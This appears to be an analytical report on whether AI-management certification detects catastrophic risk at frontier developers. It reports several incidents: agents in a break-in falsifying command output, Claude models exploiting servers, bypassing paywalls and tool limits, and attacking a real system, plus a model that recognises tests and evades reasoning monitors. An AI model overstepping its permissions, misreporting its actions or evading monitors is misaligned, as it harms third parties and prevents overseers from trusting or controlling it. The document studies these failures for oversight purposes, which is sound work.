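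OpenAI instead brought in METR, Redwood Research and the security company CrowdStrike. According to Greenblatt, METR and Redwood took no payment, but their agreement with OpenAI limited the investigation to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. The investigation did not cover the effectiveness of the safeguards or the planned repairs. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but METR and Redwood did not check that estimate. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) reports that security experts still want to know which standards and controls the industry should adopt.

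Hugging Face also had a SOC 2 Type II report, according to Plushcap's *How to Comply with SOC 2 and ISO 27001 with Hugging Face*, but the agents still got in. The law firm Thompson Coburn (2026) thinks Hugging Face responded well because, beyond having a written plan, its staff understood the systems, could follow the attack in the records, and had the authority to isolate and rebuild what the agents had reached. An auditor can check for a plan in minutes, but would need a realistic drill to find out whether the staff can respond this way.

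### What Anthropic found when it looked

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described four kinds of misbehaviour by its Claude models. The models had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on their web tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal.

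In one case, a model told a police department that it might have information about a homicide, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). Anthropic found this incident itself, but the Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

More serious incidents earlier in the year had taken longer to find. In a letter to Anthropic, the US congressman Greg Casar notes that the earliest incident Anthropic disclosed in July had happened in April and gone undetected for about three months (Casar, 2026). Anthropic began reviewing its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in. Casar saw nothing to suggest that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught these incidents.

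Anthropic already had the records, but nobody had searched them for this problem. ISO/IEC 42001 includes a control on keeping event logs. A certifier that checked only whether the logs existed would have been satisfied, as the auditor of the gas detectors at La Porte was.

Reading a sample of the logs would not have helped much either. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. An auditor who picked 30 runs at random would have had about a 1 in 1,600 chance of including any of the three, and would have needed about 89,000 runs for a 95% chance of including at least one. Even Anthropic's full review missed an incident from January, which the company found only in August.

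Sampling works much better when a problem is common. In the Hugging Face case, METR and Redwood found that agents had deliberately falsified the output of their commands in more than 7% of the transcripts. An auditor who sampled 30 of those transcripts would have had about a 90% chance of including at least one falsified one, and the falsifications were easy to notice.

The incidents led to changes at Anthropic, whose *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic monitor that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test environment and alerts a human. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company also paused some training and reassigned teams until they met security criteria. Anthropic's public list of certifications does not mention the incidents or any review by a certifier, so it is unclear whether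 the certifier asked about them.

### Eleven months without a bioweapon filter

Another failure at Anthropic involved a recognised catastrophic risk. The company uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test the models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had access to the models without these filters. Outside vendors had vetted them, many with screening too weak to stop even a relatively unskilled attacker.

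A setting meant only for internal use caused the gap by switching off both the filters and the record of what they would have caught. Anthropic later used an AI model to search the conversations, and the model flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from people testing the safeguards, and staff who read those 62 found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks the gap is very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, but it now considers it more likely that similar gaps remain undiscovered.

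Anthropic held its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate throughout, and its certifier probably made an annual visit while the filters were off. Certification should be good at catching this kind of failure, because the company had already named the hazard and chosen a control. An auditor could have asked for a list of every route to the models, and for evidence that the filters ran on each one, without knowing any biology. But Anthropic had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk in its February 2026 risk report, and an auditor who relied on the company's list of routes would have missed them too.

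Anthropic disclosed the failure itself. It also raised its rating of the risk its models posed in February from very low to low, which a company that wanted only to look good would not have published.

### Models that recognise a test

According to OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, as quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, the model showed more signs than its predecessor of detecting when it was being evaluated. Detecting a test does not necessarily change how a model behaves, but if it does, the behavior an auditor samples no longer represents ordinary use.

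Suppose a model passed 10,000 tests but recognised 90% of them and behaved well whenever it did. Only the other 1,000 would be evidence of how it behaves outside tests, so the 3/n rule would put the upper bound on its failure rate at 3 in 1,000, ten times higher than if all 10,000 counted. If the model recognised every test, even a million passes would provide no evidence about its behaviour outside tests. The auditor does not know how many tests the model recognised, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

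Auditors would do better to make the tests harder to recognise, or to examine records of real use, than to add more tests of the same kind, which would not solve the problem. They could also run each task twice, once with obvious signs of a test and once without, and compare the results. If the model misbehaved in none of 1,000 obvious tests but in 12 of 1,000 disguised ones, they would know not to trust the first result.

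Anthropic tried something similar after one of its incidents, in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real system while convinced that it was in a simulation. When researchers edited the transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still attacked. In this case, the model's belief that it was being tested had apparently not made it behave better.

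Auditors could read the model's reasoning as well as its answers, and OpenAI has greatly expanded this kind of automatic monitoring since July. But according to the same system card, GPT-6.2 Astra was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. An auditor relying on such a monitor would need to know how often it misses something, which could change with every new model.

### Looking for displacement

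There is no good public example of a company answering questions about dangerous capabilities by pointing to its certificates, of buyers accepting a certificate in place of a capability test, or of safety staff losing time to audits. Any of these would be direct evidence that certification has displaced work on catastrophic risk at a frontier developer.

Some marketing could lead readers to think that certification covers catastrophic risks. Plushcap's summary of Anthropic's 2025 announcement describes the company's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as independent validation of "a comprehensive framework to identify and mitigate potential risks". A reader could easily take that to include biological weapons. But the announcement also refers to Anthropic's separate public safety policy, so the company was not offering the certificate as a substitute for that policy. State of AI explains that a SOC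 2 report does not show whether a model is safe, then suggests using ISO/IEC 42001 to find out. This is bad advice for anyone worried about catastrophe, since a company can get the certificate without any test for dangerous capabilities.

Buyers seem to find certificates reassuring. BriefGlance's *Workato's AI Governance Earns ISO 42001, Setting a New Trust Standard* quotes an executive at a customer of Workato, a business software company, who says the certificate "gives our team something concrete to point to". But Workato does not build frontier models, and even without the certificate its customers would be unlikely to have tested its software for help with weapons.

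When outsiders asked hard questions in 2026, the companies mostly responded with evidence other than certificates. By Casar's account, Anthropic replied to Congress with a review of test runs, follow-up experiments and a promise of an independent investigation by METR. Casar found the answers inadequate, but did not complain that Anthropic had used its certificates to avoid the questions.

There is also no evidence that certification helped safety staff. Nobody has publicly described an ISO/IEC 42001 audit that found a dangerous gap at a frontier developer or led one to expand a safety team. The security criteria for Anthropic's reassigned teams came after the incidents, and no source connects those criteria to a certifier.

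Either effect could exist without outsiders noticing, because audits are confidential and an engineer who loses two weeks to one is unlikely to announce it. Nobody appears to have tracked how a safety team's work changes around an audit. Both companies have promised to hire outside auditors under the White House accord, which would give them a good opportunity to track this.
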